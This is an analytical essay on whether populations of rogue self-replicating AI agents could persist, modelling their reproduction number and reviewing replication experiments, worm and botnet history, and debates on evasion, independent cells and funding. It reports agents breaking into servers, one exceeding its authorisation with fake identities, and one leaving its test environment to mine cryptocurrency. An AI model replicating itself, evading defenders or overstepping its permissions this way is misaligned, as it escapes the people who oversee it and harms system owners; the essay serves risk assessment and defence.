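Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, describe the typical life of a population with a carrying capacity. It either dies out early or grows to near that capacity in a time proportional to the capacity's logarithm. If it grows, it stays near capacity for a time exponential in the capacity, and its final decline is again short. In one example, a population with a capacity of 1,000 is expected to last tens of thousands of generations before falling to half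 that size. They conclude that the real dangers to such populations are trends and changing environments, which their model leaves out.

Changing conditions can greatly shorten the average wait for extinction. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) explains that when the changes are strong and rapid, the wait rises only as a power of the carrying capacity. If that power were one, doubling the capacity would only double the wait. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) finds that when strong changes last a long time, the wait doesn't depend on capacity at all. The wait for the total catastrophe considered earlier doesn't depend on capacity either. At a 5% chance per month, it averages 20 months, so the population with 100 machines would not last three million years.

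A cooperating population is also more fragile than its size suggests. Assaf and Meerson show that if a population has a critical size, bad luck only has to take it from its stable size down to the critical one, after which it almost inevitably declines. In the example where detection rises with size, the expected population stops growing at about 2,000 members and starts to shrink below about 870. Seven failed attempts in a row would take it from the first size to the second, and the chance that the next seven all fail is about 16%.

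### What "persist" should mean

In these models, every population with a limited number of machines eventually dies out, so a useful claim that rogue agents would persist has to specify a period and a minimum size, such as at least 100 running instances for two years. It should also specify whether new founders keep arriving and whether defences stay the same.

For an established population in stable conditions, the average wait is enough to answer such a question. Ovaskainen and Meerson note that extinction times in this case follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−t/average wait). In the example with 20 machines, an established population has about a 50% chance of surviving one year and a 3% chance of surviving five.

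The average can be misleading for a population that has just started. With 100 machines and an R of 2, a lineage with one founder has roughly a 50% chance of dying out early, usually within a few instance lifetimes. The model predicts that a lineage that survives this stage will last for millions of years, though the machines, the AI models and the defences would all have changed by then.

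## What replication experiments measure and what they leave out

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, but not how many viable copies an agent makes on average before it dies. That average is R = a/f, where a is the chance that an attempt yields a viable copy and f is the chance that an attempt kills the agent. Most experiments report a success rate per attempt, which estimates a if the copies counted as successes are viable. A few also measure how long copying takes or whether a copy can make another, but almost none measure f.

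### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked two openly available models to make running copies of themselves. Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* gives success rates between 50% and 90%. The task was fairly easy because the agent started with a working installation of its own model and had to set up a second one on the same computer. It didn't need to find a machine, break into it or avoid anyone.

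The group tested 32 AI systems in March 2025, with ten trials each, and 11 of them copied themselves. Air and colleagues report that one of these, Qwen2.5-32B, had a 70% success rate with direct access to the target. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. If every failure killed the agent, R would be about 0.5 at the low end of that range and 14 at the high end.

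*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) split replication into 201 smaller tasks, covering obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying onto new computers and staying there. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models did well at tasks such as using cloud computing companies' websites, but struggled to install themselves on the machines and keep their access. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every task might still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

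RepliBench scores also depend on agents being able to retry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 6.7% of them would score 50%.

According to figures that Air and colleagues cite, the success rate in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model spontaneously try to replicate.

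### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade combined the steps in more than 1,000 experiments, in which agents had to break into servers and install working models there. The table shows the results for the first server, excluding runs in which the model refused. The last column is an illustrative calculation of R that assumes every failed attempt kills the agent.

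| Model running the agent | Runs | Success rate | R if every failure were fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 81% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 16% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 13% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0% | 0 |

When every failure is fatal, f is 1 − a, so a success rate of 81% gives an R of 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. R rises steeply at high success rates, from 4 at 80% to 9 at 90%.

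Where the last column is below one, it also gives the largest share of failures that can be fatal without R dropping below one. For R to exceed one, fewer than half of failures can be fatal at a 33% success rate, and fewer than about a quarter at 19%.

Small samples make these figures imprecise. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's success rate is about 65% to 90%, which gives an R between 1.9 and 9.3 if every failure is fatal. For Qwen3.6-27B, the range is 22% to 47%, which gives an R between 0.3 and 0.9 under the same assumption. GPT-5.1 failed 85 times in a row, but its true success rate could still be 3.5%. An agent with that success rate could have an R above one if fewer than one attempt in 30 killed it.

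Many of the failures look recoverable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the server in 30 of its 47 runs, but it started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying in only 15 of those. Missing a step like that needn't harm the agent, which could try again. But the researchers ended each run and reset the machines, so the experiment didn't show what the agents would have done next.

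Refusals are harder to interpret. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%. Those rates would be too low for a criminal's agents, since their owner could rephrase the request or remove the safety training from an open model. In a population without an owner, a copy that always refuses its inherited instructions is not viable, so leaving it out would make R too high.

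### Whether the copies can copy

The 81% result for Claude Opus 4.6 can't support a forecast of endless growth, because the copies it installed were Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In the all-fatal case, a Claude founder would make 4.3 Qwen copies on average, but each of those would have an R of only 0.23, so the founder's lineage would end after an average of about 5.6 copies in total. A Claude agent could keep adding Qwen copies for as long as it ran, but each copy's lineage would also die out.

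To test whether copies were viable, Air and colleagues restarted snapshots of servers on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and had those copies attack new servers. These second-generation attempts succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). Third-generation attempts succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs without refusals (6%), but the model refused in another 327 runs.

If each instance had only one attempt, then at the measured rates 1,000 founders would make about 191 copies, those would make 17, and the 17 would make one. Lasting growth would therefore require copies to survive failed attempts and retry many times.

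The servers were different at each stage, so the drop from 19% to 9% and 6% doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. The second-generation copies were better at breaking in, gaining full control in 94% of runs compared with 64% for the original. They did worse at the later steps, and only 22 of the 49 that found the model's files transferred them. The 95% ranges for the first two rates also overlap (10% to 32% and 5% to 15%). To separate the effects of generation and server, researchers would have to run originals and copies against the same server.

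Starting from snapshots also leaves out some failures. Every later run began with a saved copy that the researchers had already seen working, so that copy could not have crashed or lost its server between the save and the run. If many runs used the same snapshot, they were repeated tests of one copy, and any flaw in it would have affected them all.

### The chain across three continents

One experiment ran without snapshots. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the copy there made another in Finland, and that one made another in India. The three replications took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

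The three-hop chain is the best evidence so far that copies can be viable over several generations, but it is weak evidence about the success rate per hop. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as low as 37%, because at that rate three hops in a row would still succeed 5% of the time. A 37% rate would give an R of about 0.6 if failures were fatal. At the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on the first server, such a chain would happen once in 27 tries. The chain may have been lucky, or these machines may have been easier. To treat the three hops as a fair sample, we would also need to know how many chains the researchers started.

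The set-up could not have shown growth either. Each instance had only one machine to attack, so it could make at most one copy, and the best possible result was a single unbroken chain of copies.

### What an hour per copy implies

Air and colleagues say one replication usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. The comparison makes R look very large, because instances that had a half-life of ten days and finished a copy every hour would each make about 350 copies on average before dying.

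But the hour covers only the time from the start of an attack to a working copy. The agents already knew the address of a server with a suitable processor, whereas in the real world they would have to find one. Suppose, again for illustration, that an instance has a half-life of ten days and that failed attempts do it no harm. To keep R at one, each instance would need to find a new target about every 12 days at a success rate of 81%, every five days at 33% and every 21 hours at 6%.

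The researchers did not test how quickly agents find targets. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable servers that have the right processors and can be broken into. If so, search time matters more than the hour of copying, but there is no measurement of it to use in the formula.

### Why the targets matter

Palisade built its servers to be broken into. Each had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that limits repeated requests or raises an alarm. Each also stored login details where the agent could reach them, which real web applications rarely do. An agent's chance of success against a typical server on the internet would therefore be far lower than the measured rates.

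The missing defences also affect f. Nobody was watching the network, so a clumsy attempt could not get an agent caught, and the agents did not have to pay for their machines. The tests gave the agents easier targets than they would face outside the tests and removed the most likely causes of death.

The low success rate in the study doesn't show that R would be below one in practice. An agent can try many servers and skip the difficult ones, and most failed break-ins might have no consequences. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and one in 2,000 got the agent shut down, R would be 2. The effect of a low success rate on R therefore depends on how risky each attempt is, which the experiments didn't measure. The study may also understate the success rate, because its agents used general-purpose software that nobody had tuned for the task, and stronger models have come out since.

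Palisade also made a public simulator of how agents would spread, as The Decoder describes. The growth it shows is based on the assumption that agents would be as effective in the real world as in Palisade's tests.

Several experts were more concerned about criminals than about agents acting on their own, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A criminal who keeps launching agents adds to the population without relying on replication, so a low R would be less reassuring than after a single escape.

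### Copying onto cheap devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported tests on hardware that is much easier to find. They first tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar devices. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This result is relevant to one step at which Qwen3.6-27B often failed in Palisade's tests.

The researchers then built a sealed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, had to find the other machines, install a model on each and continue from there. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open model in the test completed the full cycle, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 reached seven in the fifth trial, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article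 about the study.

The result can't be converted into R because the network filled up. 量子位 describes the first instance as running on one of the eight machines, which left room for only seven copies. The eight instances therefore averaged seven-eighths of a copy each, and no agent could have scored higher, however good it was at copying.

It is also doubtful that the copies were viable. GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the work from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, on them. The installed model could answer requests, but copying still depended on the server. In a real outbreak of this kind, shutting down the server would stop all copying unless the agent had a replacement.

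Kurtzer objected that the experiment involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered it to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar points, according to The Dispute Index. Kurtzer is strictly right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 never copied itself, and largely right about hacking, since the machines accepted connections without a login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged both limits and called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The objection about agency matters less here because the experiment tested ability.

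*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that avoids the separate server. The program spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices, running open models for reasoning on some of the machines it took over and using others to extend its reach. Counting every compromised machine as a birth would overstate R for such a program, because a smart device that can't run the model may be unable to start a copy by itself.

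### Notes that survive a failure

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether agents could learn from failed predecessors. When an agent got stuck while setting up a model on new hardware, their software started a new agent and gave it the earlier one's notes. 量子位 reports that the success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no retraining. Giving the small model access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, apparently because the small model couldn't come up with the right questions.

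If those were success rates for whole copies and every failure were fatal, R would rise from 0.8 to between 1.6 and 5.3. Inherited notes could therefore, in principle, raise R above the threshold. But in the experiment, the researchers' software kept the notes safe. An agent that lost its machine would also lose its notes unless it had stored them elsewhere or already passed them to a copy. The "generations" were also successive attempts at one job, so the test shows that retries can improve, which the formula R = a/f doesn't account for, but not that a spreading population would improve from parent to child.

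### A doubling time without deaths

Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator on household devices to double in days. They say small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 only if they kept improving at their historical rate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would take a day or more.

A copying time is close to a doubling time only if few instances die. The 15 television boxes that ran a larger model together show how much deaths could matter. Suppose hijacked boxes become unavailable independently, each with a half-life of 30 days. If losing any one box killed the instance, a group of 15 would have a half-life of only two days. R would then be 2.4 if a copy took one day, 1 if it took two days and 0.5 if it took three. R would be much higher if the agent could recover by quickly replacing a lost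 box.

Defenders could also shorten the half-life. Televisions and ovens rarely send each other files of several gigabytes, so internet providers could notice the transfers and cut off the customers involved. Copying would then put agents at risk, which would raise f directly. We would learn more about R from a test in which a simulated provider looked for such transfers than from a faster copying time.

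### Replication under threat of shutdown

The February 2026 risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closest to testing replication when copies can be lost. In its experiment, an automated process can remove an agent's copies while the agent is working. Palisade's and Anthropic's tests did not combine copying with the removal of copies.

Even so, the researchers choose how often the process runs and how much it removes, so the result shows only whether an agent can keep up with that death rate. If the process removed half of the instances every hour, an agent would need to make each copy in under an hour. The test can't show how often hosting companies or device owners would terminate real instances. Unlike an investigator, an automatic process also doesn't learn from what it finds.

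Other work measures whether agents try to copy themselves under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and faced operational pressures. How often agents try affects the birth rate, but an attempt may not produce a viable copy.

### Estimating R from lineages that die out

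If agents do escape, their lineages may be small and short-lived at first. Epidemiologists face the same situation with infections that people catch from animals but rarely pass on, and they estimate R from the sizes of the resulting clusters. The method relies on the earlier result that a subcritical lineage averages 1/(1 − R) instances, including the founder. Turning this around gives

R = 1 − 1/(average lineage size)

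Suppose investigators trace 40 founders whose lineages have all died out, with a total of 100 instances including the founders. The average lineage size is 2.5, so R is about 0.6. Dividing the 60 copies by the 100 instances that could have made them gives the same result.

The precision of the estimate of R depends on how unevenly the copies are spread among the instances. If they are spread at random, the 95% range is roughly 0.45 to 0.75. But if the 60 copies came from four instances that made 15 each, the estimate depends on only four events, so R could easily be far from 0.6, even above one. In case A, where R is 1.5, the lineages of all 40 founders would die out 8% of the time.

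Small lineages are also the easiest to miss. If 22 of the 40 founders made no copies and nobody noticed them, the other 18 lineages would have 78 members, an average of 4.3 each, and the estimate of R would rise to 0.77.

Looking only at lineages that have ended causes the opposite error. In the birth-death process, lineages that die out when R is 2 have the same sizes as lineages with an R of one-half, averaging two members in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires counting the lineages that are still going as well. If R were 2, half of all founders would start lasting lineages, and the chance that 20 founders would all fail would be about one in a million.

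The method doesn't apply to a chain that researchers stop early, like the one across three continents, which had four members when they ended it. Dividing births by deaths would still give a valid estimate for such an experiment if it ran long enough for some deaths to occur. This one produced three births and no deaths that could be attributed to the agents or their surroundings.

### An experiment that counts births and deaths

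To measure R, researchers would need to let agents fail, recover, copy themselves and die in the same experiment. They could do this on a network with no internet connection. It would need far more machines than the agents were likely to fill, with a realistic mixture of suitable and unsuitable ones. Each instance would pay for its machine from a limited budget. An automated defender would look for suspicious activity and remove what it found, under rules set before the experiment began.

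Researchers would leave agents running after failed attempts and record whether they tried again, how long that took and what finally stopped them. They would also record the parent of every copy. If a copy stopped running before making any of its own, they would restart a snapshot of it on a protected machine, next to an easy target, to see whether it could have copied itself.

A fairly small experiment could detect a large R. With 60 births and 30 deaths, the estimate of R would be 2, and the 95% range would be about 1.3 to 3.1 if the events were independent. They might not be, because one decision by the defender could remove many instances at once. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the whole experiment with founders built by different people, rather than add more copies to a single run.

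The most useful experiments would vary the defender's speed and the share of suitable machines to find the combinations at which R crosses one. Surveys of real networks could then show which of those combinations is closest to actual conditions. Only records of real incidents can show how long defenders take to act, because a laboratory experiment measures how an agent responds to a delay chosen in advance, such as two days.

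## Computer worms and botnets that outlasted their individual copies

Self-copying software has circulated outside laboratories since the 1980s, and people have recorded how it spread and disappeared. A computer virus travels on disks or program files that people pass to each other. A worm spreads over a network without anyone's help. A botnet is a group of infected machines controlled by the same operators. Owners constantly clean, patch or scrap infected machines, so these populations last only if new infections replace the lost ones.

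### Why most early viruses stayed rare

Researchers at IBM began applying the birth-death process to computer viruses in 1991, counting each new infection as a birth and each clean-up as a death. As in the general model, a virus could spread widely only if its birth rate exceeded its death rate. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reviews this work.

IBM recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, to see which viruses were spreading. Kephart and White report in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that only 15% to 20% of the known viruses had appeared there. In 1991, ten viruses caused 69% of the incidents, and half of the other 73 appeared just once. In the last quarter of that year, about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from outside. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), most viruses are rare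 partly because they are below the threshold.

The sizes of the incidents give a rough estimate of R inside these companies. The average incident infected 3.4 PCs when IBM's countermeasures were new and 1.6 PCs in 1991. If each incident was a lineage that died out, the formula R = 1 − 1/(average lineage size) gives an R of about 0.71 for the earlier period and 0.38 for 1991. The true values were probably somewhat higher, because the averages include incidents of size zero, in which someone caught an infected diskette before it reached any PC.

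Viruses kept appearing in these companies only because people kept bringing in infected diskettes. Outside the companies, the most common viruses were stable or spreading, so their R was at least one. R therefore depended on the surroundings as much as on the program.

Even the successful viruses spread more slowly than some people had forecast. Kephart and White fitted an exponential curve to the incidents in the first three quarters of 1990 and got a doubling time of 4.7 months. That curve predicted a ninefold rise by the end of 1991, but they recorded a rise of only 2.5 times. They attributed the slower spread to people mostly exchanging software within small circles, where an infected machine soon runs out of new machines to infect. A doubling time based on the first few copies of an AI agent could mislead forecasters in the same way.

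### Why some common viruses disappeared

White and colleagues concluded that viruses rose and fell worldwide more because computers changed than because of anti-virus software, although the software did reduce the size of outbreaks within companies. Even old versions of the software could detect all the common viruses, yet some of those viruses declined while others spread.

The Brain virus depended on people starting their PCs from diskettes, and it nearly vanished once most PCs had hard disks. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, could spread only through a PC's first diskette drive. It had started on 5.25-inch diskettes, so it declined as manufacturers switched that drive to 3.5-inch diskettes.

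Jerusalem, which infected program files, was among the most common viruses in 1990 but caused only five incidents in IBM's sample in 1994. A side effect that had been harmless led to its decline when PC users switched to Windows. Viruses of this kind often kept Windows from starting, so owners had to remove them to get back to work. Viruses that left Windows running could go unnoticed for much longer.

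A worldwide purge in March 1992 had a smaller lasting effect. Alarming news reports about a virus called Michelangelo led huge numbers of people to check their PCs. They found many other viruses too, and they found one of these, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of viruses dropped for a few months and then rose again. The purge was a common shock that removed many copies, but it didn't permanently change the birth and death rates of the viruses that survived.

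### Code Red and the 11,930 contacts

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 web servers in under 14 hours in July 2001. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, model the early spread of such worms as a Galton-Watson process. Each infected machine contacts addresses at random. There were 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible internet addresses, and about 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. The chance that one contact finds a vulnerable machine is therefore

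p = 360,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0000838

If an infected machine makes M contacts before someone removes it, the number of copies it makes follows a binomial distribution with mean R = M × p. Extinction is certain if R is at most one, which means

M ≤ 4,294,967,296 / 360,000 ≈ 11,930.5

So the worm dies out if each machine makes at most 11,930 contacts, and has some chance of lasting if each makes more. For Slammer, a later worm with about 120,000 vulnerable machines, the same division gives a limit of 35,791 contacts per machine.

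Code Red spread across the internet within a day even though more than 99.99% of its contacts failed. It could do this because the failures were recoverable. Trying an empty address took a fraction of a second and left the infected machine running. In the formula R = a/f, R was large because f was far smaller than a, even though a was tiny.

Sellke and colleagues simulated Code Red at six contacts a second. At that speed, an infected machine takes about 33 minutes to make 11,930 contacts, the number that produces one new infection on average. To hold R at one, defenders would have had to remove the average infection within that time, but most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw.

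Sellke and colleagues propose limiting the number of different addresses that a machine may contact over a period such as a month. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until someone has checked it. With a limit of 10,000, each infected machine infects an average of 0.84 others (R = 0.84), and an outbreak that starts with ten infected machines has a 95% chance of infecting no more than 150 in total. A limit of 5,000 lowers that total to 27. Ordinary users would rarely notice the limit. In 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at a research laboratory, the busiest machine contacted only about 4,000 addresses. The limit also works against slow worms, which can evade a limit on contacts per second.

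However, nearly every machine would need the limit. Early in the outbreak, a vulnerable machine without one that made six contacts a second for 14 hours would produce about 25 copies. If more than about 2.3% of vulnerable machines had no limit, R would exceed one even if all the others were limited to 5,000 contacts. The threshold also assumes random contacts. An AI agent that chose its targets well enough to succeed once in 100 contacts would reach R = 1 with only 100 contacts.

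### Conficker after its operators lost control

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, is the closest known case to a self-copying population that nobody controls. Its operators sent instructions through internet domains that the infected machines looked up every day. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those domains, which cut the operators off from most of the botnet. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm first exploited.

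*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the infected machines from February 2009 to September 2014 by recording their attempts to reach the domains. In most of the 62 countries studied, the number of infections kept growing long after the operators lost control, typically peaking around the end of 2010. Owners were cleaning and replacing machines throughout that time, but the worm was infecting others faster, so R was above one for well over a year without human direction. This is evidence that a population can grow while constantly losing members.

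After the peak, the number of infections fell by about 37% a year in the median country, apparently because few vulnerable machines were left. This long decline is weaker evidence for the population argument, because the number would have fallen just as fast if the worm had stopped copying itself and each infection had lasted about two years on average.

Conficker declined over years. eWeek reported more than 7 million infected internet addresses in October 2009, and Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over 6 million infected systems the following spring. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, cited an estimate of up to 500,000.

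These counts used different methods, so the drop between the first two doesn't contradict the growth that Asghari and colleagues found. One machine can appear under several addresses if its internet provider keeps changing its address, and several machines can share one address. To limit repeat counting of the same machine, Asghari and colleagues counted addresses by the hour, which misses many machines but gives a more reliable trend.

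If a million infections had kept falling by 37% a year from September 2014, only about 100,000 would have remained by mid-2019. The higher estimate could come from a different counting method. The decline may also have slowed, since owners would have cleaned or replaced the easiest machines first.

Some of the hardest machines to clean are in factories and other industrial sites. They are too old for modern security software and too important to switch off. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes infections that have lasted for years at these sites, and in some cases for decades. According to *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post about that work, investigators often find 10 to 70 different worms at one site.

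Conficker also lasted because it did little that anyone noticed. Several countries ran national programmes to help people clean infected machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these made infections decline faster. They suggest that internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. A population of AI agents that drew little attention might have a low death rate for the same reason.

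### Emotet and the return of its operators

Criminals used the Emotet botnet to install other malware and sold access to it. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. They then used the servers to send infected machines an update that removed Emotet in April. Very few copies survived this common shock because the update went to every machine still in contact with the servers.

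Emotet was back by November 2021. Criminals installed a new version on machines already in another botnet, TrickBot, and used them to start spreading it again, so the new infections did not descend from copies that the police had missed.

Emotet's return therefore isn't evidence that a population can survive the failure of most of its members, because the old lineages had ended or no longer mattered and people had started new ones. Its earlier growth is also poor evidence, because its operators kept updating the software and organising the emails that spread it. The case does show that eliminating a population may achieve little if someone can launch another.

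### How AI agents differ from worms

| | Worms | AI agents | Effect on the agents' R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a copy | 376 bytes for Slammer | About 50 kilobytes of instructions, or up to 119 gigabytes of weights in Palisade's tests | Lowers it for agents that carry large models |
| Hardware | An ordinary PC or server | A machine that can run the model, or access to a hosted one | Lowers it |
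| Running costs | Almost none | Rent, model fees or heavy use of someone else's machine | Lowers it |
| Adaptability | Fixed unless an operator updates it | Can try new methods and change its own instructions | Mostly raises it |
| Dependence on people | Can spread alone, but needs operators to change | May need no operator, but may rely on a hosted model | Could do either |

The size of a copy may matter less than expected. A machine infected with Code Red made six contacts a second and at first averaged one copy every 33 minutes. The AI agents that Palisade tested across three continents took 54 minutes per copy, including the transfer of the model. But Palisade gave its agents their targets, while Code Red's time includes searching for them. Large transfers are also easier to notice and more likely to fail partway.

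Hardware limits could make a much larger difference. If only one in 100 of the machines vulnerable to Code Red had been able to run a copy, the threshold would have risen from 11,930 contacts to about 1.19 million. Agents that copy only their instructions avoid most of this problem.

Running costs affect the death rate. An AI agent can be shut down when its bills go unpaid, but a PC infected with Conficker kept working, and its owner unknowingly paid for the worm's electricity. Small models running on unmonitored devices would be more like Conficker in this respect.

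The agents' main advantage is that they can adapt. Stoned could not switch to another diskette drive, and most of Code Red's contacts went to addresses with nothing to attack. An agent can look for suitable targets, work out why an attempt failed and try something else. This could raise the success rate of each attempt and keep R from falling when a company fixes one flaw. An agent needs a much higher success rate than a worm, though, because it can't make thousands of attempts in half an hour. Adaptability also makes agents less reliable than worms, whose copies all run the same code as their parents. An agent might refuse to continue, misread its instructions or damage them while editing.

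Conficker kept spreading without its operators, but they could no longer send it new methods. An AI agent might develop new methods itself, doing some of the work that Emotet's operators did. But an agent that runs on a hosted model depends on the company hosting it. Conficker didn't depend on any company, which is one reason it was so hard to get rid of.

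## Arguments over whether rogue AI populations would persist

Writers who expect rogue AI agents to be hard to get rid of seldom mention R, but their arguments depend on the things that determine it. In those terms, the case for persistence has four premises:

1. Instances make more than one viable copy each, on average, before they die.
2. Their failures are independent enough that no ordinary mishap ends them all.
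3. They keep finding new machines and money.
4. Defenders can neither raise the death rate enough nor strike every instance together.

An agent good enough to copy itself reliably would probably also be better at earning money and avoiding detection, so if one of the four premises is true, the others are more likely to be true as well. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore give too low a figure for the whole argument. For example, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance would get 24%.

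### Could agents replace themselves?

Zhou and Freeman expect that within months, small models will be able to copy themselves across household devices. Some writers on OpenClaw-like agents think copying is already easy for agents that use a hosted model, because such an agent mainly needs a server and a way to pay for the model.

Sceptics reply that the most capable models are too big to spread this way. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently self-replicate because it needs so much hardware. Some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At one byte per parameter, five trillion parameters would fill five terabytes, which would take about 11 hours to send at one gigabit per second and more than four and a half days at 100 megabits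 per second. A participant in a 2024 online debate about autonomous replication estimated that running a model of that size would take eight to 12 servers, each with eight H100s.

A replicator doesn't have to be the best model available, but a smaller one makes more mistakes. In early 2026, models small enough to copy easily were unreliable, and agents that used a better hosted model depended on the company that ran it. One OpenClaw user argued that the danger would become serious once open models matched Claude Opus 4.6, and expected that to take six to nine months. In October, the open model GLM-5.2 completed the whole replication process in Anthropic's tests. This gives the prediction some support, but the tests were easier than the real world.

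This gap between test targets and defended systems is the best reason to doubt that R is above one today. Experts interviewed by Live Science pointed out that a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. However, agents don't need to succeed against well-defended companies if they can find enough neglected machines, because R depends on their average success rate across the machines they actually try.

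Another objection is that agents struggle with routine obstacles. A commenter on the OpenClaw argument reported that almost every agent they had used failed a common test for telling people from bots, which would make it hard to open accounts with hosting companies. An incident the following summer weakened this objection. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute describing an agent that went beyond what the institute had authorised during security testing. The agent created several fake identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a public software project. An agent that can do this can probably open a hosting account too. But the agent set off the institute's security alert when it tried to get around a network restriction, so the incident also supports the sceptics' view that agents would get caught.

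Even an agent that gets onto a new server may not stay there. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Later experiments measured higher success rates but did not show how long copies would last against real defenders. The premise that R exceeds one therefore remains unproven.

### Would their failures be independent enough?

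In the 2024 debate, one participant argued that AIs of roughly human ability could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Each would manage its own security and operations, so the discovery of one would not expose the rest. The participant pointed out that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with enormous resources.

The comparison with an insurgency is weaker than it looks because insurgents have different habits, whereas cells that run the same model would tend to solve the same problem in the same way. Investigators who learned how one cell operated could search for others like it. A sceptical commenter on OpenClaw-like agents similarly argued that replicators would probably come to rely too heavily on one method and so be easier to shut down.

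Agents could vary their methods or switch between models, but each cell would then have to find methods that worked instead of reusing proven ones, which would lower its birth rate. Cells that avoided all contact for safety would also lose the benefits of cooperation and could not restart one another after a purge.

Some kinds of agents fail more independently than others. In early 2026, only a few companies offered models good enough to run an agent for long periods, and even some people who worried about OpenClaw-like agents thought these companies could intervene effectively. The agents that were easiest to copy were therefore also the easiest to stop all at once. Small models running on scattered devices would be much less exposed to one company's decision, but in October they could not yet complete the replication process. As open models improve, fewer agents will face this trade-off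 between being able to replicate and being hard to stop together.

### Would machines and money keep coming?

Participants in the 2024 debate agreed that a great many suitable processors, including ordinary gaming cards, were already in circulation and that nobody tracked most of them. The week before, one participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. A sceptic accepted that stopping AIs from making money through crime might be hard, but thought stopping them from paying for computing would be relatively easy. The reply was that some countries would keep laxer rules even if the United States and its allies imposed strict ones.

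The participant who argued for persistence claimed only that rogue AIs might be hard to shut down completely. They thought governments could keep the AIs away from most of the world's processors, and did not expect the AIs to hold even 5% of the supply. An R above one while the population is small would be enough for the AIs to persist, even with a low carrying capacity.

Money is a more immediate problem for agents that rent their servers and models. Writers on OpenClaw-like agents list possible sources including freelance work, donations, scams and payment details that an agent's owner had given it. Many attempts to build self-funding agents have failed, though some have succeeded. In a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent found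 a source of income without being told to, but it used someone else's hardware, and a lineage needs more than money.

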